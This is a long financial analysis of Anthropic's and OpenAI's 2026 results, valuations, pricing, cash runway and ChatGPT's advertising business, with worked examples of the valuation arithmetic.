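Anthropic recorded an enormous loss because investors had decided that it was worth far more than before. The loss came from loans that investors could swap for shares. If an investor lends a company $1 billion and can swap the loan for shares now worth $1 billion, and the share price then triples, the investor has a claim on $3 billion of shares and the company records a $2 billion loss. No cash leaves the company. The other shareholders bear the loss, because they will own a smaller part of a more valuable business.

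The operating loss, which leaves out such charges, was $693 million. Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating result that excludes stock-based pay and non-cash charitable gifts. On that basis it made a profit of $1.6 billion, or 10% of revenue. The adjusted margin was −13% in the first quarter and 19% in the second.

Anthropic's revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter, but its operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones, and had taken a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the amended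 prospectus that the adjusted margin fell to 15%. A week earlier, Mowshowitz had cited a Bloomberg figure of 11%, which the prospectus supersedes.

A 15% margin on $17.0 billion is an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion. The donation charge accounts for $2.0 billion of the gap between that and the operating loss, so stock-based pay must account for most of the remaining $1.1 billion. Donation matching might shrink, but stock-based pay is a regular cost of employing people rivals want to hire. A lab that stopped giving its researchers shares would have to pay them more cash or lose some of them. The operating loss is therefore the better measure of whether the business pays for itself, though adjusted profit is more useful for judging whether it will run out of money.

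The adjusted figure includes the expensive computing. If the same capacity had cost a quarter less, Anthropic would have saved $1.25 billion and made an operating profit of nearly $700 million, even after the donations. Anthropic expects to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity, although that means committing to years of payments.

Anthropic's cash flow has been better than its profits. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion in the first half and, by Sacra's figures, $6.6 billion over nine months, so they produced about $2.7 billion in the third quarter despite the operating loss. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts capital spending in the first half at $482 million, which left $3.45 billion. Capital spending will probably rise steeply, because Anthropic has started to buy chips for some data centres instead of renting them.

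Tully also tracks Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on computing, including computing for research. It rose from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to $1.72 in the third quarter. The ratio falls when a lab's prices drop and also when the lab trains a larger model.

### OpenAI's losses

| 2026, in $ billions | Anthropic's revenue | Anthropic's operating result | OpenAI's revenue | OpenAI's operating result |
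|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.7 | −1.7 | 5.7 | −9.3 |
| Second quarter | 11.6 | +1.0 | 6.7 | −12.3 |
| Third quarter | 17.0 | −0.6 | 10 | Not public |

OpenAI's losses grew faster than its sales in the first half of the year. It lost $1.63 for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter and $1.84 in the second. *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI told investors its growth had sped up since it launched new models in July.

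OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and had a net loss of about $38.5 billion, according to audited accounts that Zitron obtained (*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, 2026). The net loss was larger than total spending, which again suggests accounting charges. The operating loss that year was about $21 billion, going by 张's comparison with the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI lost as much in the first six months of 2026.

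OpenAI has used up cash more slowly than these losses suggest. Reuters' *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports* (2026) puts the cash outflow at well under half the operating loss. Stock-based pay of $2.3 billion explains part of the difference, and bills that weren't yet due may explain some of the rest.

OpenAI reportedly expects the outflow to grow to $25 billion for the whole of 2026 and $57 billion in 2027. On those forecasts, the $73 billion it held at the end of March would last until late 2027. But its cash had risen by only $33 billion since December, so most of the $122 billion that investors promised in March hadn't yet arrived. If they pay in full, OpenAI should get well past July 2027, the date by which Mallaby expected it to run out. It would still need new investors, since it doesn't expect to break even before 2029 or 2030.

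OpenAI's revenue is shifting from consumers to businesses, which may help. Consumer subscriptions brought in about 60% of its revenue in early 2026, but by November its president was saying that businesses provided most of it. Such a quick change is plausible. In July alone, business revenue grew by 32% and total revenue by about 20%. At those rates, a business share of 40% would pass half in three months.

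### Whether each model repays its own cost

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a 2025 interview that a lab can lose money every year even if each of its models is profitable. His example uses round numbers and leaves out the cost of running the models. A lab spends $100 million training a model in 2023, and the model earns $200 million in 2024. In 2024 the lab also spends $1 billion training a second model, which earns $2 billion in 2025, while the lab is spending $10 billion on a third.

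| Year | Earned by the current model | Spent on the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

In Amodei's example, each model earns twice what it cost, but the company's loss grows about tenfold a year because each new model costs ten times as much as the last. If a model costs C and earns r times C after the cost of serving customers, and the next model costs g times C, the company's profit is (r − g) × C. Here r is 2 and g is 10, so the company loses 8C. If the next model cost only 1.5 times as much, the company would make a profit of half of C. On this view, the losses come from the growth in training costs, and they end when a new model costs less than the previous one earns.

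Anthropic reached that point sooner than the example would suggest, because its revenue grew faster than its research spending. In the first half of 2026 its gross profit was $13.9 billion, or 1.4 times its research spending, before the other costs that produced the small loss. OpenAI's gross profit of $2.2 billion in the first quarter covered about a quarter of its $8.6 billion in research spending. OpenAI's accounts would look the same whether it is in the middle of Amodei's sequence, with a larger model about to earn its money back, or its models will never repay their costs.

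The usual objection is that a model may not stay ahead of its rivals long enough to repay its cost. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and brings in $2 billion a month, after running costs, until rivals match it. Lower prices then reduce that income to $500 million a month, and the lab replaces the model nine months after launch. The model earns $13.5 billion if rivals take six months to match it, but only $9 billion, less than it cost, if they take three.

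A second objection applies even when every model makes a profit. Amodei's calculation treats the next model as an optional investment. A factory owner can decide against building a second factory and keep selling from the first for twenty years, but a lab that skips a generation may keep its customers for only a few months. Much of the next model's cost is therefore more like upkeep than expansion and should be counted as a cost of staying in business. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic makes an even stronger claim in its prospectus, that it will lose to its rivals unless its models take over the work of improving their successors.

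Competition determines how much of the spending is upkeep. If a lab's rivals spend ten times as much on their next models, it has to do the same to keep its place. If all the labs slowed down, their existing models would keep their value for longer and the profits in Amodei's example would appear. A shortage of investors' money could force both pure labs to slow down, but Google could carry on using its profits from search advertising. A pure lab is safest if its own sales can pay for research on Google's scale, as Anthropic's almost do.

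The profit from any one model is also hard to measure. Much research spending goes on experiments that feed into several models or lead nowhere, and a customer who signed up for one model usually moves to its successor. Comparing a company's total gross profit with its total research spending is a better way to judge whether it can pay its bills than accounting for each model separately.

### Falling prices

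OpenAI cut the prices of two models at the end of July, GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% and GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. Anthropic estimates that its own price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters. Without them, its revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%, so greater use added far more revenue than the cuts removed.

A price cut hurts a lab with low margins much more than one with high margins. Suppose two labs each charge $10 for a million tokens. Serving those tokens costs the first lab $1.50, for a gross margin of 85%, and the second $6.10, for a margin of 39%. If both cut the price to $8, the first lab's gross profit on a million tokens falls from $8.50 to $6.50, so it needs to sell 31% more to earn what it did before. The second lab's falls from $3.90 to $1.90, so it needs to sell slightly more than twice as much.

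These are the two companies' average margins across many products, so they don't show what OpenAI earns on Luna. But an 80% cut would lower the price to $2, which is below the second lab's cost and barely above the first's. A lab can afford such a cut only if its costs have fallen too or it is willing to lose money to win customers. Anthropic appears better placed for a price war than OpenAI, even though OpenAI has cut prices more aggressively.

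Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, push prices down in a different way. A company that hosts one doesn't have to recover the cost of training it, so competition can push the price down towards the cost of the computing needed to run it. The best open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed ones. One of them is Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot released in July 2026. American companies such as Fireworks run it on servers in the United States and promise not to keep customers' data, which removes one reason for American businesses to avoid a Chinese model.

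Whether a three-month lead is worth paying for depends on the cost of mistakes. Suppose a job costs $25 with the best closed model, which fails one time in ten, and $2 with an open-weight model, which fails one time in five. If an engineer can fix each failure for $100, the expected cost is $35 with the closed model and $22 with the open one. If each failure costs $300, the closed model is cheaper, at $55 compared with $62. As both kinds of model improve, open models can do more jobs, but customers may also start to give the best models harder work.

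So far, enough customers have found harder work for its models to keep Anthropic growing. Its 85% margin is from the months before Kimi K3 came out, so it is weak evidence of how Anthropic fares against that model. Better evidence comes from the third quarter, when Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion. However, according to CBINEWS, the Wall Street Journal reported in its coverage of OpenAI's price cuts that businesses had become more careful about AI spending and were moving some tasks to cheap Chinese models.

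### Customers who can leave

Many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than Anthropic sold in the third quarter. The company now offers discounts to customers who sign for several years and promise a minimum spend, giving up some margin for more predictable revenue.

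Anthropic's existing customers, however, have been spending far more. Net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that the customers it had a year earlier were spending nine times as much in total, even accounting for those who had left. But businesses were discovering what agents could do that year, so the figure is weak evidence of whether they would stay with Anthropic if a rival had a clearly better model.

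Anthropic got 74% of its revenue in the year to September from about 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000, and $2.2 million on average. The five largest accounted for about 25% of revenue over the first nine months of 2026 but only 21% in the third quarter, which implies around 29% in the first half. No customer accounted for more than 10%. If two average-sized customers among the top five had left before the third quarter, Anthropic would have lost about $1.4 billion in revenue and $1.2 billion in gross profit, which is nearly half its adjusted profit for the quarter. It could survive that, though it would have less to spend on the next model.

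Some large customers have reason to leave Anthropic because it competes with them. Spellbook, which uses AI to review contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal in the same market, according to Sacra. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so it needs Anthropic less. A lab that earns more by selling finished products may lose some of the companies that build on its models.

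Anthropic may also have to turn some customers away. It estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its rules, which would be about $2 billion over nine months.

### The change in the third quarter

In the third quarter OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50%, slightly faster than Anthropic's 47%. In the second quarter OpenAI's had grown by only 18% and Anthropic's by 144%. Anthropic still added more revenue in the third quarter, $5.4 billion against OpenAI's $3.3 billion.

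The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's recovery to new models, price cuts and a greater focus on agents. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had become less attractive by comparison, because users disliked several versions of Opus, data retention rules made Fable harder for some businesses to adopt, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use models less in the summer, which would explain Anthropic's slowdown but not OpenAI's recovery.

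Anthropic's slowdown may have been short. The company put its run-rate revenue at $65 billion in July, and its third-quarter sales were equivalent to $68 billion a year, so revenue can't have grown much in August and September. Sacra estimates that the run rate reached $80 billion by the end of October. Companies don't always calculate run rates the same way as reported revenue, so the monthly pattern is approximate.

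The quarter supports the claim that customers switch quickly when a rival improves. But the business Anthropic may have missed seems to have gone largely to OpenAI, another pure lab, and a lab can win back lost business in the next quarter. Losing business is more dangerous for a lab with fixed bills to pay in the meantime. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to survive several poor quarters, while OpenAI would have to get through them with much larger losses.

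## What a trillion-dollar valuation assumes

The investors who bought Anthropic's shares in November at a $1.5 trillion valuation were paying for profits the company doesn't make yet. Working backwards from the price gives a rough idea of how large those profits have to become.

### From a price to the revenue it needs

An investor who buys shares in a risky company wants a good return, say 10% a year for five years. If the company pays no dividends, all of that has to come from a higher share price.

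1. At 10% a year, $1.5 trillion becomes 1.5 × 1.1⁵, or about $2.4 trillion, after five years.
2. If investors then pay 25 times yearly earnings, a company worth $2.4 trillion has to earn about $97 billion a year.
3. If it keeps 25% of its revenue as net profit, it needs revenue of about $387 billion.
4. Sacra's third-quarter figure for Anthropic works out at about $68 billion a year. Revenue therefore has to grow 5.7-fold, which is about 42% a year.

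Nvidia earned $120.1 billion on revenue of $215.9 billion in its last fiscal year, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic would need four fifths of Nvidia's profit but nearly twice its revenue, because Nvidia keeps 56% of its revenue as profit.

Growth of 42% a year would be a sharp slowdown for Anthropic. The American bank Citizens expects Anthropic's revenue to rise from $52.5 billion in 2026 to $137 billion in 2027, according to 金融界's *Citizens Bank首次覆盖Anthropic 给予跑赢大盘评级及125美元目标价* (2026). The 2026 figure looks safe, since it requires $19.3 billion in the fourth quarter, slightly less than the company's October run rate implies. If the 2027 figure is also right, revenue would then have to grow by about 30% a year for four more years.

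The margin is a bigger leap. After American corporate tax of 21%, a net margin of 25% requires an operating margin of about 32%, and Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter. The research firm Melius expects a margin of more than 30% in the long run, with earnings above $5 a share, according to 钛媒体's *Melius给予Anthropic“买入”评级，目标价155美元*. With 18 billion shares, total earnings would be more than $90 billion, close to the earnings needed to justify the listing price.

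New shares raise the target because they split the company's value among more shares. Even the fully diluted $1.5 trillion leaves out shares that Anthropic will grant to staff or sell later. If the number of shares grew by 3% a year, the company would have to be worth $2.8 trillion in five years, with revenue of $448 billion, for today's buyers to earn their 10%. Shares sold for cash hurt those buyers less than shares given to staff, since the company can invest the money.

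The answer also depends heavily on the margin and the multiple. The table gives the yearly revenue Anthropic would need after five years, with the yearly growth rate in brackets.

| Net margin | 15 times earnings | 25 times earnings | 35 times earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $1,074 billion (74%) | $644 billion (57%) | $460 billion (47%) |
| 25% | $644 billion (57%) | $387 billion (42%) | $276 billion (32%) |
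| 35% | $460 billion (47%) | $276 billion (32%) | $197 billion (24%) |

The margin and the multiple tend to move together. A price war would cut Anthropic's margin and its growth prospects, so investors would pay a lower multiple. The company would then need more than $1 trillion of revenue to justify the valuation. A lasting lead over its rivals would raise both the margin and the multiple, and $197 billion of revenue might be enough.

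The earnings multiple also assumes future growth. An investor who wants a 10% annual return and pays 25 times earnings needs those earnings to grow by 6% a year indefinitely, even if the company pays all of them out. At 15 times earnings, 3.3% growth is enough.

### How published estimates compare

In June, when Anthropic was valued at $965 billion, PitchBook calculated that it would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify that price. That is about the same revenue for a much lower price. PitchBook assumed a return of 12% a year and growth of 3% after 2030, which values the company at about 11 times its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment. It said this was conservative for a company that might still be growing fast.

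In PitchBook's most optimistic scenario, Anthropic is worth $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion, a range that includes the listing price. That scenario requires a gross margin of at least 55%. Anthropic's published margin is 85%, but PitchBook appears to have counted all computing, including computing for research, as a cost of sales. Calculated that way, Anthropic's margin was 52% in the second quarter and 42% in the third, based on Tully's figures for revenue per dollar of computing. The third-quarter margin fits PitchBook's middle scenario, in which Anthropic is worth $550 billion to $875 billion.

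New York University professor Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, valued the company at $1.48 trillion shortly before it listed. He reached that figure by assuming revenue of about $1 trillion in 2036 and an operating margin of 27.5%, as 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026) reports. If revenue grew steadily to that level, it would rise 31% a year for ten years and reach only about $260 billion after five. But a company still growing by 31% a year would be worth much more than 25 times its earnings, so both calculations can give about $1.5 trillion. Damodaran's range for 2036 revenue is $200 billion to $1.5 trillion.

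The investment firm Coatue, which co-led a funding round for Anthropic in February, reached almost exactly the target value in the first calculation with far less revenue. According to Newcomer, it projected revenue of $200 billion in 2031 and a value of $2.4 trillion. Coatue valued Anthropic at 50 times its profit before interest, tax and depreciation. At 25 times, the same forecast gives $1.2 trillion, less than the listing price.

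At the other extreme, the research firm New Constructs thought Anthropic might be worth $144 billion. *'Most ridiculous IPO of 2026'* (Dina, 2026) also reports the firm's view that Anthropic would need twice Nvidia's profits by 2035 to justify a $2 trillion price. The $144 billion is only about $12 billion more than the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held at the end of September. Such a low value makes sense only if the burden of Anthropic's computing contracts nearly offsets the benefit of its future profits.

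Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, objects to this exercise, arguing that the inputs matter far more than the mathematics and that nobody can know them for a company this new. Even forecasts over much shorter periods have gone wrong. In April, FutureSearch (2026) put only a 10% chance on a first-day market value above $1.04 trillion, and it was $1.28 trillion. Working backwards from the valuation is still useful because it shows what a buyer has to believe, without requiring a forecast.

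A buyer has to believe that the company's average value across possible futures justifies the price, and that average may be quite different from the most likely outcome. If Anthropic had a 40% chance of being worth $5 trillion in five years and a 60% chance of being worth $0.7 trillion, the average would be $2.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion would be a fair price today. The company would still have a 60% chance of losing over half its value. An investor with many other holdings can accept those odds much more comfortably than a lab that needs to keep raising money.

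### Whether model sales alone could be enough

Anthropic has put its potential market at $30 trillion a year, which Fortune (2026) notes is about the size of the whole American economy. Revenue of $387 billion would be only 1.3% of that, but even a small share may be hard to win, because the $30 trillion is what Anthropic could earn if it captured all the spending it regards as relevant.

A better test is how much each user would have to pay. If 100 million office workers used Claude, revenue of $387 billion would require $3,870 a year from each of them. Anthropic's most expensive individual subscription costs $2,400 a year. For an employer, $3,870 would add about 5% to the cost of an employee who costs $80,000 a year. The lowest revenue figure in the table, $197 billion, would require $1,970 per worker, and the highest would require $10,740.

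Companies are unlikely to pay thousands of dollars per worker out of their software budgets. The broker Canaccord expects labs to compete instead for what companies now spend on labour, as AI moves from helping employees to doing their work (新浪财经, *Canaccord首次覆盖Anthropic给予“买入”评级*, 2026). Programming agents are the best evidence for this so far.

On that view, model sales alone could plausibly reach the $197 billion to $276 billion that Anthropic needs if its margin is 35% and investors pay at least 25 times earnings. Reaching the central figure of $387 billion would also require agents to take over a good deal of work outside programming. With a margin of 15%, Anthropic would need $460 billion even at the highest multiple, from customers who have pushed prices down close to cost. A second source of income, such as advertising, would help most in that case.

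### Trading since the listing

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, 34% above the offer price, but lost more than half of that gain by the close. They fell over 10% the next day (Dina (2026), *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). Much of the cause was outside the company. Nvidia's shares fell 14% the same day, and by then had lost 47.5% since 6 October. The Nasdaq Composite had lost 17.9% over the same period (Bomey (2026), *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*).

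Anthropic's shares dropped below $83 for the first time on 24 November and closed at $81.92. MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026) gives $73.85 as the low. The shares closed above $100 for the first time on 30 November, after Amodei proposed a framework for AI regulation. They reached a record $124.17 on 4 December before falling to $114.44.

The method above gives required revenue of $344 billion at $73.85 and $578 billion at $124.17. It is hard to find news about Anthropic's business in those two weeks that would justify such a change. Amodei had even said that the company was delaying the first stage of training its next model until January.

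Index funds probably explain some of the recovery, because they have to buy a stock once it joins the index they follow, whatever its price. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) reports that the index company MSCI added Anthropic at the close on 30 November, and cites an estimate that such funds could buy up to 30% of the shares on offer. *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) notes that entry to the Nasdaq 100 was also approaching. Since the public offering covered only about 6% of Anthropic's fully diluted shares, a modest amount of buying can move the value of the whole company.

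### What analysts expect

By 1 December at least a dozen analysts recommended buying the shares, three were neutral and none recommended selling. Their price targets included $105 from New Street Research, $120 from Wedbush, $135 from Canaccord, $150 from Needham and $155 from Melius. Multiplied by the full share count, these targets value Anthropic at $1.9 trillion to $2.8 trillion.

Needham's Scott Berg points to demand for programming agents. Citizens likes that all seven founders still help run the company and that Claude runs on four kinds of chip. Melius expects customers to use more tokens while research takes a smaller share of revenue. The assumption about research is the most important, and the least certain if rivals force Anthropic to keep spending.

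New Street has the lowest of these price targets but one of the highest revenue forecasts, at more than $500 billion in 2030 (Seyfferth, 2026, *New Street empfiehlt Anthropic-Aktie mit Kursziel 105 Dollar*). Even very fast growth evidently doesn't justify a much higher price unless margins rise too.

The lack of "sell" ratings is weak evidence, because brokers seldom tell clients to sell. Goldman Sachs, whose revenue forecasts are nearly the same as Citizens', was also one of the banks that ran the listing. *Wall Street calls Anthropic ‘a steal’ and ‘generational opportunity’* (Chittum, 2026) quotes one sceptic, fund manager Ken Mahoney, who cites a Financial Times estimate that Anthropic needs over $600 billion in annual revenue to earn an adequate return on its infrastructure commitments. That is close to the table's figure for a 15% margin and a multiple of 25.

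Facebook's shares fell 54% below their offer price in 2012 and recovered the next year, after the company learned to make money from advertising on phones. Some optimists compare Anthropic to Facebook, but that recovery gives little reason for optimism about a lab that plans to rely on model sales.

### Which shares to count

Around midday on the first day of trading, Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed a price of $96, a market value of $1.27 trillion and 7.58 billion shares outstanding. These figures are inconsistent, because 7.58 billion shares at $96 are worth only $728 billion.

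The likely reason is that Anthropic has several classes of shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls the voting shares Class A and the business partners' non-voting shares Class N. Both classes have the same financial rights. The 7.58 billion may count only Class A shares, while the market value may include both classes.

| Shares counted | Number | Value at $83 | Value at $114.44 |
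|---|---|---|---|
| Probably Class A only | 7.58 billion | $0.63 trillion | $0.87 trillion |
| Probably all issued shares | About 13.2 billion | $1.10 trillion | $1.51 trillion |
| Fully diluted | About 18.1 billion | $1.50 trillion | $2.07 trillion |

Singh's *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* gets two valuations from one prospectus because of the same difference. The full count is the best one for working backwards, because everyone with a claim on the company will share in its future value. It overstates the total slightly, since people with options usually pay something to convert them. Using the middle count would cut the revenue needed from $387 billion to $282 billion at the same listing price per share.

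### OpenAI's private valuation

OpenAI has no public share price, so its valuation comes from negotiations with a few investors. In June it filed confidentially for a listing, but said that some of its plans would probably be easier as a private company (CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). When it cut the target for its autumn funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, it also lowered the valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, still 47% above its March valuation.

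金融界's *OpenAI总裁确认2027年上市* (2026) attributes the difficulty to falling AI shares, expensive computing, falling token prices and Anthropic's listing, which competes for the same investors' money. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, travelled to Abu Dhabi to seek money from its state funds.

The lower valuation dilutes OpenAI's existing owners only slightly more. Selling $20 billion of shares means giving up 1.6% of the company at a $1.25 trillion valuation, compared with 1.4% at $1.4 trillion. The missing $10 billion matters more because it would have covered about two months of OpenAI's expected cash outflow in 2027.

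With the same return, multiple and margin as before, a valuation of $1.25 trillion requires revenue of $322 billion in five years. That is eight times OpenAI's third-quarter rate, or growth of 52% a year. The true requirement is slightly easier to meet, because OpenAI's revenue leaves out the resellers' share. Together, the two labs would need about $709 billion a year, or $7,090 from each of those 100 million office workers, not counting anything the workers buy from Google. Both valuations can be right only if the market becomes very large and most of it goes to the pure labs rather than to platform companies.

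### How the share price affects independence

A high valuation makes a lab hard to buy. With shares at $114.44, a bidder offering 30% above the market price would need about $2.7 trillion, which rules out nearly everyone. A high valuation also lets the lab buy other companies by issuing fewer new shares. Buying a $20 billion start-up would take new shares equal to 1% of a company worth $2 trillion, but 4% of one worth $500 billion.

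If its valuation collapsed, the lab would have to sell a much larger stake to raise the same money. Raising $100 billion would increase the number of shares by 5% at a valuation of $2 trillion and by 20% at $500 billion. At the lower valuation, staff would also need four times as many shares to receive the same pay, and some would leave for richer companies. The lab might not be able to borrow enough instead. Damodaran gives Anthropic's credit rating as BB+, one step below investment grade, and lenders would probably charge more if its prospects got worse.

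If a buyer pays in shares, what matters is the lab's price relative to its own. If both companies' shares fall by half, the buyer still has to give up as large a stake in itself to acquire the lab. The lab is at greater risk of a takeover when its shares fall much further than the buyer's, which might happen if investors lost faith in AI model sales but still trusted search advertising.

A low share price wouldn't by itself let anyone take over Anthropic, because its founders would still hold most of the general votes. They would have to agree to a sale, and would be most likely to do so if the company ran out of cash. Damodaran complains that concentrated founder control leaves public shareholders with no influence, and PitchBook listed it among its reasons to own fewer shares. Some investors may therefore pay less for a company that they can't sell to a bidder without the founders' agreement,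 though many accepted the terms in November.

### Anthropic's cash and its yearly bills

Anthropic has about $250 billion, including the money from its listing. It doesn't currently need this to run the business, since its operations bring in more cash than they use. In June, PitchBook thought the money from private investors would last through 2028 even without a listing.

Anthropic's bills will grow, however. It spent about $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, a rate of $40 billion a year. Singh puts its infrastructure commitments at nearly $901 billion, more than other estimates, perhaps because the figure includes more kinds of contract. If $900 billion fell due evenly over six years, Anthropic would owe $150 billion a year. With another $40 billion a year for staff and other costs, it would need $190 billion.

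| Yearly revenue | Yearly shortfall | How long $250 billion would last |
|---|---|---|
| $68 billion, the third-quarter rate | $122 billion | About 2 years |
| $137 billion, the Citizens forecast for 2027 | $53 billion | Almost 5 years |
| $190 billion | None | Indefinitely |

Actual payments will probably start lower and rise, which would give Anthropic more time. It can also end some contracts early. PitchBook reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, and that either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Ending it would save Anthropic $15 billion a year but leave it with less capacity to sell. Anthropic could therefore survive a long fall in its share price as long as revenue kept growing roughly as forecast. If revenue stopped growing, it would have to renegotiate its contracts or raise more money within a few years, probably at a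 much lower share price.

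## Advertising and commissions on purchases

About 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week and nearly 100 million pay for it, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). In February 2026 OpenAI began showing ads to some of the other 1.1 billion, and it has told investors to expect $100 billion a year from ads by 2030. That is nearly a third of the revenue it needs within five years to justify its latest valuation. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads.

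### Why a chatbot differs from a search page

Advertising suits a service that most users won't pay for. Someone who would never spend $20 a month on ChatGPT may still book a hotel through it, and the hotel will pay to reach them. Ad revenue also comes from many small advertisers, so it doesn't make a lab depend on a single large funder.

A chatbot has less room for ads than a search engine. A search page can show several ads around its list of links, and people expect to click on something there. A chatbot gives one answer, and a good answer leaves little reason to click. Some advertisers on ChatGPT reported that fewer than 1% of people who saw their ads clicked on them, according to Cafetech in English's *OpenAI’s ambitious (and unrealistic?) advertising targets* (2026). Many conversations, such as a student's questions about algebra, also give advertisers nothing to sell.

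Answers also cost more to produce than search results. OpenAI recommends in its help pages that advertisers start by bidding $3 to $5 a click. At $4 a click and a click rate of 1%, each ad shown earns 4 cents. If an answer costs 1 cent to generate and one answer in ten carries an ad, the lab earns 0.4 cents per answer and loses 0.6 cents. It would need an ad on one answer in four to break even, while a search engine that spends a tenth of a cent on each page would make a profit with ads on one page in ten.

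Chatbots have the advantage that users explain what they want. A person who types "running shoes" into a search engine might tell a chatbot that they have flat feet, a marathon in May and a budget of $150. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes that Google and Meta have to infer much of this. Better information makes each click worth more. If a shop earns $40 on each sale and one click in twenty leads to a sale, it can afford to pay $2 a click. If three clicks in twenty lead to a sale, it can afford $6.

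But suspicion that advertisers influence its answers would hurt a chatbot's business more than a search engine's. A search user can compare an ad with the ordinary links beside it, whereas a chatbot's user often sees a single recommendation and can't tell what produced it. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, argued in a 1998 paper that search engines funded by advertising would be biased towards advertisers. Google later became the largest advertising company in the world, so users evidently tolerate some conflict of interest. They may tolerate less from an assistant they consult about their marriage or debts.

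### How ads came to ChatGPT

In 2024 Sam Altman told an audience at Harvard that he found ads combined with AI "uniquely unsettling" and thought of them as a last resort. By 2025 he was praising the ads on Instagram. OpenAI announced its advertising plans in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* on 16 January 2026 and started a test in the United States on 9 February.

The ads appear to logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. More expensive plans have none. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Ads appear below the answer in a separate box labeled "sponsored". During the test, OpenAI ruled out ads near discussions of health, mental health and politics, and in accounts it believed belonged to people under 18.

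Advertisers on ChatGPT describe the conversations they want to appear in, using up to 280 characters of ordinary language (*LLM Ads Explained*, 2026), rather than bidding for keywords as they do on a search engine. Osmundson (2026) writes in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a custom model then uses several messages to infer what the user wants and runs an auction among the advertisers.

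OpenAI describes this as a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. It doesn't give the exact formula, but a common version multiplies each bid by the estimated chance of a click. Suppose a shoe shop bids $5 a click and has a 1% chance of getting one, while a running club bids $3 and has a 2% chance. The shop scores 5 and the club 6, so the club wins. It pays only the $2.50 a click needed to match the shop's score. The user sees the more relevant ad, and OpenAI expects to earn 5 cents each time the ad is shown.

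OpenAI promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would not show conversations to advertisers, sell them users' data, or design ChatGPT to maximise the time people spend on it. Outsiders can check how an ad is labelled and where it appears, but they can't easily check whether advertising affects how OpenAI trains the model that writes the answers.

The privacy promise concerns what advertisers receive, which is totals such as views and clicks. But advertisers also send information to OpenAI. By August many were using its "pixel", code on their websites that reports what visitors do after clicking, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI can therefore learn about some of its users' purchases on those websites.

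### Revenue so far

Within two months of launch, ChatGPT ads were earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. The rate reached $1 billion by 31 August. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in early December that it had been $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, the online sales day on 30 November (EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026)). Retailers spend heavily on ads around that day, so $2 billion is the safer guide to an ordinary month.

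Part of the growth came from new countries. Businesses in 63 countries could buy ads by late September, up from one country in April (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*). Even so, $3 billion a year from ads would be only 6% of OpenAI's revenue, which was about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*.

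OpenAI's targets are much higher. It told investors to expect ad revenue of $2.5 billion in 2026, $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030. The 2026 target is for the whole year's revenue, so reaching a $3 billion annual pace during the year does not mean OpenAI will meet it. If revenue rose steadily between the reported figures, then stayed at that pace through December, ads would bring in about $0.9 billion in 2026. In September an analyst quoted in EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* (2026) already expected OpenAI to miss its goals, despite what he called "amazing speed".

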